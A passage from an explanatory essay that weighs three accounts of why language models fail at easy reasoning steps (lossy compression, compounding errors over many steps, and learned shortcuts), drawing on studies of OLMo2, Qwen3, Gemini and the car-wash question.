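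They applied this measure to saved versions of OLMo2 7B from different points in its training, using 10,000 samples of web text. During an initial fitting phase, the model's vectors gained information about the text that followed. Once its prediction loss began to level off, a long compression phase started, in which the vectors lost information about the earlier text but kept what they had about the later text, and the optimality score rose. The 32-billion-weight version followed the same path. The 1-billion-weight version completed the fitting phase but then wavered and drifted slowly away from the optimum, which suggests a model can be too small to compress its training data well.

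Across 47 open models from six families, optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. The amount of information about the later text alone had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08), while the amount about the earlier text had a negative one (−0.38). Optimality did not predict how well models followed precise instructions, such as a word limit. A correlation of 0.52 is moderate, and the 47 models are not independent cases because models from one family share data and methods.

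The researchers simplified their measurements in several ways. They could not compute the true bottleneck curve for large vocabularies, so they compared the models with a straight line, which is a looser limit. They estimated the information in contexts of only one to four tokens, although the samples ran to 512. They also used each vector's direction and ignored its length. Earlier researchers, studying simpler networks, had questioned whether a compression phase is general or necessary for good performance. In OLMo2 7B, the same two phases appeared with other text samples and estimator settings, so the pattern is less likely to come from one choice of method, although all of those runs used the same simplifications.

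For explaining elementary errors, it matters more that the study measured vectors rather than weights. A vector that drops detail about the sentence the model is reading is different from weights that never stored a fact from the training text. The benchmark result also doesn't support the idea that compression itself is harmful, since the models that compressed best tended to score highest. If compression causes failures, they must depend on what a particular model discards, which an average score over six benchmarks doesn't measure.

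### From lost detail to a failed step

The compression hypothesis explains the failures as a chain of causes. The training text contains far more than the weights can hold. Training lowers the average loss, so the weights store common patterns and keep little or nothing of rare details. An easy step in a problem may depend on one of these details, such as an exception to a pattern or a condition that decides which of two similar methods applies. The weights don't distinguish this case from the common one, so the model gives the common continuation the highest probability. The wrong step reads as fluently as a right one, and the model continues from it.

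Some of the known failures fit this chain well. Advice to walk short distances is common, but text explaining that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed is presumably rare, because hardly anyone needs to be told. The models that answered an altered chameleon puzzle with the solution to the famous version made much the same mistake as the photocopier.

Lossy compression probably doesn't explain the similar failures of Bhatia's model for the 15 puzzle. Compression can't lose information that the training text never contained, and this model's training set probably had no starting boards like the ones it failed on.

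The DVD sum is the hardest failure to explain by compression, because the addition required no fact from the training text. If compression caused the wrong total, it must have damaged the model's procedure for adding.

### The objection that rules are short

A good compressor should keep the rules of arithmetic, as Chiang pointed out in the same essay. He imagined a file with a million examples of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The best way to compress it would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would reproduce every example in the file and solve any other problem of the same kind.

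Storing a method for addition takes far less space than storing the answers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a list of their sums would take nearly 9 million bits. Column addition needs a short instruction to work from right to left and a table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. Each entry gives a digit and a new carry, so the table takes fewer than 900 bits. At 2 bits per weight, the list would fill over 4 million weights and the table about 430. A compressor short of space should therefore keep the table rather than the list.

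Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, offers evidence that facts and procedures do differ in this way. Earlier work found that models' ability on standard benchmarks, relative to their size, doubles about every three and a half months. A model with 7 billion weights can now match one from 2023 with 70 billion. Li tested models on some 1,300 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models did not know measurably more than older ones of the same size. Li concludes that developers can fit reasoning into fewer weights but can't do the same with facts. Some standard benchmarks also test knowledge, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two. Still, the result goes against the simplest form of the compression view, because a shortage of space should make a model lose obscure facts long before it loses simple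 procedures such as carrying a 1.

In 2023, Chiang reported that GPT-3 added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly nearly every time but got only 10 per cent of five-digit problems right, and that its wrong answers suggested it wasn't carrying the 1. The web contains plenty of explanations of carrying. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, GPT-3's weights could hold some 350 billion bits, so it almost certainly had room for a 900-bit table. Something other than a shortage of space must have kept it from learning to carry.

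Defenders of the compression view have three replies. One is that training rewards a low average loss, and an elementary step may hardly affect the average. Suppose a certain kind of problem depends on a single token that occurs once in a million tokens, and learning the rule would cut the loss on that token by 2 nats (a nat is the unit of −log p with natural logarithms). That is enough to raise the token's probability from 13 to 96 per cent, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.000002 nats per token. Cutting the loss by 0.0002 nats on a word that makes up a hundredth of all text would lower the average just as much.

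This arithmetic is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Something that occurs once in a million tokens occurs 4 million times in 4 trillion, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments 1,000 appearances were enough for a model to store a fact fully. A general rule such as column addition also improves prediction on every sum in the training text, not just on one rare token. The reply is strongest for narrow exceptions, because each one takes up its own space in the model and improves prediction only where that exception occurs.

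This explanation is weaker for reasoning models, since their later training rewards correct answers rather than a low average loss. If a slip makes the answer wrong, the model gets no reward, however rare the step. Chiang wrote that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply once models produced output as good as their input, and he suggested that text good enough to train new models would be a sign of this. Reasoning models already learn from chains of thought that they wrote themselves, although the check on the final answer adds information that training on their own text alone wouldn't provide.

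The second reply is that a rule a programmer can write briefly may take a long description in a neural network. In information theory, the length of the shortest program for a piece of data depends on the machine that runs it. Pan and colleagues note that changing the machine changes this length by at most a constant, but the constant need not be small. An ordinary computer has loops, exact digits and a memory for the carry. A language model has a fixed number of layers and must build all of these from multiplications and additions on vectors. It may have to build them more than once if its tokens split 4,127 and 41,270 in different places.

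How many extra weights this takes is unknown, but the number can't always be prohibitive. Bhatia's small model solved nearly every random 15 puzzle, which requires a much more complicated procedure than column addition, and the models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch learned to add four numbers. Still, if a rough method of adding gets nearly all the sums in the training text right, correcting the remaining errors may improve average accuracy too little to justify the extra weights an exact method needs.

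The last reply is that real training falls well short of ideal compression. The optimizer adjusts the weights a little at a time, and it can end up with several partial methods even when a short rule would fit the data better. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much worthless text, while still showing the models each useful fact 100 times. The models then stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the worthless text. When the researchers added a special token to the start of every useful passage, much as a web page might begin with the name of its site, the reduction went from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had the same number of weights in both cases, so a lack of space can't explain the difference.

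This reply accounts for GPT-3's trouble with carrying, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If a model can lose a rule while it has plenty of room, the cause is how it learned, not the limited capacity of its weights. "Lossy compression" then means any gap between the training text and what the model learned from it, so every error fits. To explain anything, the hypothesis has to predict which steps will fail. The obvious prediction is that steps that depend on rare details should fail first, and more often when a model has less room. Researchers can check this by deleting some of a trained model's weights, or storing them with fewer bits, and seeing which abilities it loses first.

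## The view that small errors build up over many steps

A model could also make elementary errors without having lost anything from its training text, simply because small chances of error build up over many steps. The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who was then at Meta and New York University. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

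P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

and it shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. One of his slides called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula also applies to steps of reasoning. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, the probability is 90 per cent for 10 steps, 37 per cent for 100 and less than 1 per cent for 500. A model could therefore do very well on a test of single steps and still fail most long problems made of the same steps.

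### How long a run lasts

The horizon length H is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a set level s, usually one half. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For s = 0.5, a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 has a horizon of 69 steps. At 0.999 the horizon is 693 steps, and at 0.9999 it is over 6,900. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

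A test of single steps would barely show these gains. A model with p = 0.999 has an 82 per cent chance of a perfect score on 200 one-step questions, so a better model could hardly score higher. Sinha and colleagues use this to reconcile two trends. Scores on short tests were improving more and more slowly, while the length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every seven months, according to measurements published by the research organization METR in early 2025. Under the formula, task length can keep doubling even as the gains in step accuracy become tiny.

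The number of steps a model can complete also depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. The model that can complete 693 steps half the time can complete only about 10 if it has to succeed 99 times in 100.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the three assumptions behind LeCun's formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun acknowledged that independence was doubtful, calling it "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

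If the formula is taken literally, models need extremely low error rates to write long answers correctly. An error rate of 1 per cent per token would spoil half of all answers by about the 70th token, or roughly a paragraph. For half of all 10,000-token proofs to be right, the rate would have to be about 7 in 100,000. Some models write long, correct proofs of research-level results, so either their fatal errors are that rare or they correct many of them. The formula gives the error rate that a long answer requires, but doesn't show that models can't achieve it.

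Recovery changes the result even more than a lower error rate does. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a two-state chain, in which a model is either on track or off track and has some chance of returning. Suppose the model goes off track in 1 per cent of steps and then has a 20 per cent chance per step of getting back. It will be on track about 95 per cent of the time (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01)) however long the run continues. Without recovery, the chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is 0.004 per cent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third state for failures that nothing can undo, and finds that long-run survival in its model depends mainly on how often errors are detected and repaired.

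So the strength of LeCun's argument depends on how real models behave after an error and whether their accuracy stays constant before one.

### A task with nothing to plan or recall

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only whether a model can keep carrying out a simple procedure. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model gets a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies to those three words are 88, 57 and −7. Each word determines the next step and the dictionary contains all the numbers needed, so a wrong total can't come from a bad plan or a forgotten fact.

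The researchers tested seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, running each 100 times. The models had to reply with only the total, without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain an error. Reaching that point in 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per turn.

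The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. When Sinha and colleagues gave them the numbers directly and had them keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when the models had to look up a number and update the total in the same turn. The researchers conclude that most of the difficulty lies in keeping track of the total while doing something else.

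*LEAD* (2026) reports similar failures on long puzzles when the prompt included the solution strategy, and attributes them to execution mistakes from which the models did not recover.

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no knowledge beyond the prompt. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the compression view, in which extra weights help because they hold more of the training text. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain several internal circuits for the same operation, whose errors partly cancel out, but they did not look for such circuits.

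### Errors that lead to more errors

The models' accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The fall is more surprising because Sinha and colleagues marked each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that wrote 58 instead of 57 and then correctly subtracted 64 to get −6 would be marked wrong only for the 58.

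Accuracy may have declined because the conversation grew longer, or because earlier errors led to further ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two causes, they replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Any further decline as they added errors to a history of the same length had to come from the errors.

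Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a correct history, and it fell further with each increase in the share of wrong replies. Length affected larger models less, and those with over 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even these models did worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce a likely continuation of their context, and a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

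The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence than a simple count of errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made an error in 3.1 per cent of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9 per cent of steps that followed an error. But errors would cluster like this even if none caused another, because some problems are harder than others and, in that study, the error rate also rose with the depth of the reasoning. Sinha and colleagues ruled out these explanations by changing only the history.

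However, self-conditioning can't explain a model's first error, because the context contains no earlier error to cause it. A run in the dictionary task counted as failed from its first wrong update, so Qwen3-32B would have fallen below 50 per cent just as fast without self-conditioning. The effect helps to explain why an answer that has started to go wrong keeps getting worse, but not why a single slip occurs in an otherwise sound proof.

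An error can persist through many later steps even when the model makes no new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one after another and number each reply. The model made no numbering errors in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in one reply, around step 100, and let the model continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it, although it added 1 correctly at each later step. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, the model returned to the correct number within two steps.

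The counter was also less reliable than 8,000 correct steps would suggest. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed at some point in all 20 runs. The model's accuracy at copying the record's code and adding its two numbers changed far less. So a model that has done an easy step correctly many times can still fail at it in a different context.

### What thinking changes

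The results so far come from models that answered without thinking first. When Sinha and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same no matter how many earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The other is that the software removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh. Asking models to check their earlier totals was much less effective. The extra text soon filled the context of the Gemma models, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

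Thinking also let models carry out many more steps in one reply. The researchers gave each model a list of words and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion weights, failed on lists of more than six words. The table shows the results for four models that could think first. The last column gives the constant accuracy per step that would produce the same result under the p^n formula.

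| Model | Longest list at 80 per cent accuracy | Equivalent accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, but their equivalent accuracies differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The exact lengths are uncertain because, to save money, the researchers ran the commercial models only 20 to 50 times. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may well handle longer lists. The results still count against LeCun's claim that fixing the problem requires a major redesign, since these models also write one token after another. The main change was that developers had trained them to think before answering.

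### Errors that come in clusters

If errors are not independent, p^n can be too high or too low. Suppose a model gets 99.9 per cent of steps right on half of all problems and 98 per cent right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 98.95 per cent, so p^n gives a 35 per cent chance of completing 100 steps. The actual chance is 52 per cent, since the model completes 90 per cent of the problems in the first half and 13 per cent of those in the second. p^n is too low here because the errors are concentrated in fewer problems, which leaves more problems without any errors.

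*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a gap of this kind in a test of agents, models that carry out tasks by operating other software. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 per cent of the subtasks given one at a time. If its failures were independent, it would complete a chain of 20 about 35 per cent of the time, but it completed 72.7 per cent of these chains. Part of the gap comes from lenient marking, because the grader checked the last subtask in a chain but only some of the earlier ones. The study also suggests that a model that does well early in a chain tends to do well later in it.

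In other tasks, earlier work makes later steps harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a test called ChainSWE, in which agents repair a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when each repair started from correct code, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. This drop is in accuracy per bug, so it adds to the decline that p^n would predict for a series of repairs.

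Long runs without any error are also possible. MD5 is a standard procedure for turning a file into a short code, and a single wrong bit along the way would almost certainly ruin the result. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried out the procedure through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. The paper presents the result as evidence against a p^n "wall". With p = 0.99, only 14 per cent of such runs would succeed. However, the system used a vote over repeated answers to help with the arithmetic.

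### Noise that crosses a threshold

None of these results explains why an easy step has any chance of error. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small disturbances inside the model are harmless until they add up to more than a certain amount. Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the vector a layer is computing.

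At each step of a long addition, a model needs only two digits and a carry. An ideal model would ignore everything else. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that a real model differs slightly from the ideal, so every irrelevant digit also makes a small contribution, and these contributions push the final vector away from where it should be. The model then outputs the token nearest to that vector. If the push is small, the nearest token is still the right one and the error vanishes, much as rounding 6.8 to 7 removes an error of 0.2, but if the push is too large, the model writes a wrong digit.

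To turn this into a formula, they assume that the push can go in q independent directions, which correspond roughly to the wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. Its size in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The spread of that distribution, its standard deviation, is σc, where c is the length of the task, such as the number of digits. The spread grows in proportion to c because the task uses the same few symbols over and over, so the errors tend to point the same way and add up. An output is correct if the largest push during the whole task stays below a threshold τ. The accuracy is then

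a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ².

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1) e^(−t) from t = 0 to t = y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. The result depends on r, the amount of noise, and q, the number of directions. Both have to be estimated from the model's results on each task.

With q = 2 the formula becomes simple. The first argument of γ is 1, so the integral is 1 − e^(−y), and Γ(1) is 1. That leaves

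a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table gives the accuracy for r = 0.0001. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy for a constant error rate of 0.46 per cent per step, which is the same at a length of 100.

| Length | Noise with a threshold | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

With a constant error rate, some runs fail early and accuracy declines from the start. With the threshold, the model is almost perfect up to a length of about 30, then gets much worse over a fairly short range. This comes closest, among the quantitative accounts, to the common impression that a model works coherently for a while and then suddenly goes wrong. However, the lengths in the table belong to separate tasks. The formula gives the chance that a whole task of a given length is correct, and doesn't predict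 where in the task an error will occur.

The threshold curve flattens out at long lengths. When y is small, 1 − e^(−y) is close to y, so the accuracy for q = 2 approaches 1/(rc²), and doubling the length divides it by four. For other values of q, the integral γ(q/2, y) approaches y^(q/2) divided by q/2, and since y is proportional to 1/c², the accuracy falls as c^(−q). The main text of the paper gives an exponent twice as large, which would divide the accuracy by 16 for q = 2, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with the derivation here. The table also supports this derivation, since the drop from 22 to 6 per cent is already close to a factor of four. A constant error rate produces an exponential decline, which is eventually much steeper, and in this example it gives the lower accuracy at lengths beyond about 1,000.

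### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking turned on, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks included reversing a list, adding and multiplying long numbers, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which is central to a dispute over whether such models' reasoning collapses. For several tasks the prompt spelled out the method, so the models did not have to find one.

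The curves fitted well in nearly every case, but curves that assumed a constant, independent error rate did not. According to the fitted values, Flash's accuracy at reversing lists would fall to half at about 66 items, and Pro's at about 170. Multiplication was much harder. When the models multiplied 7,869 by a longer number, Flash's accuracy would fall to half at about 8 digits and Pro's at about 12.

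The curve failed most clearly for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for different lengths. To test this, they wrote a prompt that made it split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, and its results then fitted the curve. But the best fit had q = 0.56, and a count of plausible wrong tokens can't be less than one. Across all the tasks, including ordinary addition, q ranged from 0.24 to 13.9, so it may be better to treat q as a parameter that sets the curve's shape than as a count of wrong tokens.

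A good fit is also weak evidence for what happens inside the model, because the researchers measured only whether the answers were right. The formula fitted about as well when they assumed that the contributions from irrelevant tokens were independent and so partly cancelled out, although q was then larger. Other causes can produce a similar plateau. If the chance of error at each step rose in proportion to the number of steps already taken, and accuracy at 100 steps was again 63 per cent, accuracy would be 96 per cent at 30 steps and 16 per cent at 200, without any threshold.

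A stronger test of the theory is whether it suggests a way to reduce errors. If a model attends to the wrong digits, labels should help it find the right ones. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash label each digit's place by rewriting numbers as polynomials, so that 34 became 3x + 4. According to the fitted values, Flash could then multiply numbers of about 17 digits with 50 per cent accuracy, which is twice the length it could handle before at that accuracy and better than Pro with the ordinary prompt. This supports the theory, but the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, which may explain some of the gain.

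In this theory, the "noise" depends on the input rather than on chance, and the same text always produces the same final vector. An accuracy of 63 per cent therefore means that the model fails on 37 per cent of inputs, not that it fails on any given input 37 per cent of the time. In practice, a thinking model writes different intermediate text on each run, so its errors on the same input can still vary.

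### Failures that need no long run

The build-up of errors explains failures on long, repetitive tasks well. It fits the word-counting results of Malek and colleagues, in which even o1 did badly on very long paragraphs. It also explains why a model can pass a test of single steps and still make a mistake somewhere in a long calculation.

However, many of the failures in the earlier sections happened without a long series of steps. The car-wash answer is one example. GPT-4's results on the Alice problem are another, since they varied across four versions of equal length. Bhatia's small model for the 15 puzzle is an even clearer counterexample, because it failed on the shortest solutions rather than the longest.

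The DVD sum is a borderline case. A model with a step accuracy of 99 per cent would get all eight terms right 92 per cent of the time, so an occasional wrong total is unsurprising if the accuracy is that low. But the explanation then depends on the 1 per cent error rate, which p^n assumes rather than explains. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the errors to attention to irrelevant tokens, but their formula also assumes the amount of noise. It therefore can't explain why multiplication is so much noisier than reversing a list, or why Pro's accuracy at ordinary addition was so erratic. They suspect that Pro switched between methods. If so, the errors depend on which methods a model has learned as well as on how many steps it takes.

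## The view that models learn shortcuts instead of procedures

On the shortcut view, models often learn rules that match familiar patterns instead of the procedures that problems require. Training improves a model's next-token predictions regardless of how it arrives at its probabilities, so a pattern-matching rule does as well as the proper procedure as long as the two agree on the training text. They may give different answers to a question that looks familiar but differs in one detail, even if a person would find the question very easy.

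Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gives a strong version of this view in Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why*. ChatGPT had solved an old puzzle about which of three switches controls an upstairs light bulb. Toyama thinks its successes at logic prove only that its training data contained a lot of that logic.

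### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed and tested a more cautious version of this view. They argued that a model solving a maths problem is still a next-word predictor, being used for something it was not trained to do. They predicted that its accuracy would depend on how common the task is and how probable the text of the correct answer is, even when a fixed procedure determines that answer.

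"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The best-known version, rot-13, uses 13 places and is used in online forums to hide spoilers. The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, but GPT-4 did much better on rot-13 than on rot-2, which is about 60 times rarer in internet text. Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

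To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less likely set by swapping some words for improbable ones of the same length, then shuffled the words in those sentences to make a very unlikely set. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences from rot-13 but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse the order of the words in a text, it scored 97 per cent if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53 per cent if it wasn't. Its errors often made the text more normal. For example, it changed "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" to "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

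McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

For a model that applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second wouldn't matter. A model with a rough grasp of the cipher still has several candidates left. If the coded letters fit a rare word ten times as well as a common one, but the common word is 100 times as frequent, the common word comes out ten times as probable. The researchers claim only that a model's errors should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it literally does.

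The cipher comparison is also relevant to the compression view, because a model that had stored the general method for rot-13 would have needed almost no extra space for rot-2. GPT-4's results suggest that it had learned rot-13 largely as a separate skill.

The percentages are weak evidence about current models. McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for the answer directly, though they noted that step-by-step prompts can raise accuracy substantially. They claimed that some inputs are harder than others for a language model, not that any are impossible. They also left out the effects of later stages of training.

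*Faith and Fate* (2023) made a related argument about problems that combine many small steps, such as long multiplication. It proposed that models match parts of a calculation to similar parts in their training data, and so do badly when a problem combines them in an unfamiliar way. Reasoning models can solve harder problems of this kind but still fail when the problems get hard enough, as the multiplication tests by Raju and Netrapalli showed.

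The kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). The Apple researchers also turned school word problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers but keep the reasoning the same. If a model's accuracy drops after such a change, the model probably wasn't using a general procedure, which would work for any numbers. In 2026, Faghih and colleagues reworded similar school problems and found that models were still sensitive to this sort of change.

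### Walk or drive

The car-wash question is a good test of the shortcut view because the suspected rule, "if it's close, walk", is easy to state. The question spread from a social media post of 15 February 2026, in which all four chat assistants recommended walking. Four days later, Opper published Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, in which 42 of the 53 models answered wrongly.

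That count was based on one run per model, but Opper then ran every model ten more times. Five models said "drive" every time, 15 did so in some runs, and 33 never did. So the error was repeatable for most models. The reasons given in the wrong answers were much the same, such as the short distance and the fuel saved by walking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, even though its answer included the point that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" in the single run, on the grounds that producing the food a walker burns causes more pollution than the car. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

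Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer is not accessible to the 33 models that never gave it is probably too strong. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a structured prompt called STAR improved results on the question for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the 33, though with only 20 runs per prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs with the STAR prompt alone. When STAR was placed inside two longer prompts, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one and six of 20 with the other. In the second set of 20, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. A model can therefore state the relevant fact and still give the answer associated with a short distance.

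A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took the car into account, either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model would also say "drive" if it had merely learned that driving is the safe choice. To separate the two, they gave seven open models the question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the results with a question about going out for coffee. They measured

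s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when walking is more probable. A score of 2.4 means that walking is 11 times as probable as driving. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First tested distance that favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 1 km |
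| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

In every model, the score for the car wash fell with distance much as the score for coffee did, with a correlation of at least 0.80. The car wash score was lower by a roughly constant amount, which averaged between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Even the smallest of these shifts multiplies the odds of driving rather than walking by about seven. The errand therefore influenced the models' choices, but at short range the distance outweighed it. For example, Qwen3-8B favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and driving to one 200 metres away, although the car has to be there in both cases.

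GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance because it had so little tendency to recommend walking. In Opper's test, which used different wording and had the model write a reason, the same model said "drive" in only one of ten runs. Li and colleagues scored the two answer words directly, without letting the models write reasoning, so their curves describe immediate answers.

They also replaced each phrase in turn to estimate how much more the distance mattered than the goal. When they used contradictory phrases, such as "100km away" for the distance and "buy a coffee" for the goal, the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect in the six models that said "walk". With vaguer phrases, the range was 1.2 to 19. Because the result depends heavily on the replacement text, they treat it only as a sign that the distance mattered more.

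For a broader test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement and so reverses the right answer. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, removes the problem of weight. Ten models, in versions available in July 2026, chose between two options in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time when the hidden requirement applied. In 18 per cent of trials where the edit had removed the requirement, it still chose as if the requirement applied. The human raters did this in 10 per cent of trials, and the other models in 12 to 39 per cent.

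Scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination were the hardest. GPT-5.4 got 47 per cent of these right, and when the errand was to go across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model said "drive" 46 per cent of the time. The failure therefore extends beyond one famous question. But the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, distinguished the two versions of each scenario about as well as the human raters did.

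The results on these pairs also cast doubt on whether prompting can fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, including one to think step by step and one to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell the versions apart, and the gain was small. The perfect score with the STAR prompt would be more convincing if the same prompt had also led the model to recommend walking when the errand was to buy a gift card at the car wash.

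### Inside an addition

Behaviour alone can't show which method a model uses, so some researchers have looked at the model's internal computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They ran one problem, replaced the output of a single component with its output from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted from 158 towards 38. A larger shift means that the component contributes more to the answer.

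They found that a few attention components copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. A neuron here is a number that the layer computes from the vector. When it is large, it adds a fixed pattern to the vector that makes certain tokens more probable. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

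Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but more of the rules raise the probability of 158 than of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and describe it as neither memorization nor a proper algorithm.

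To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons that implemented a given rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and by less on other problems. They also examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in training. The rules built up gradually from early on, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

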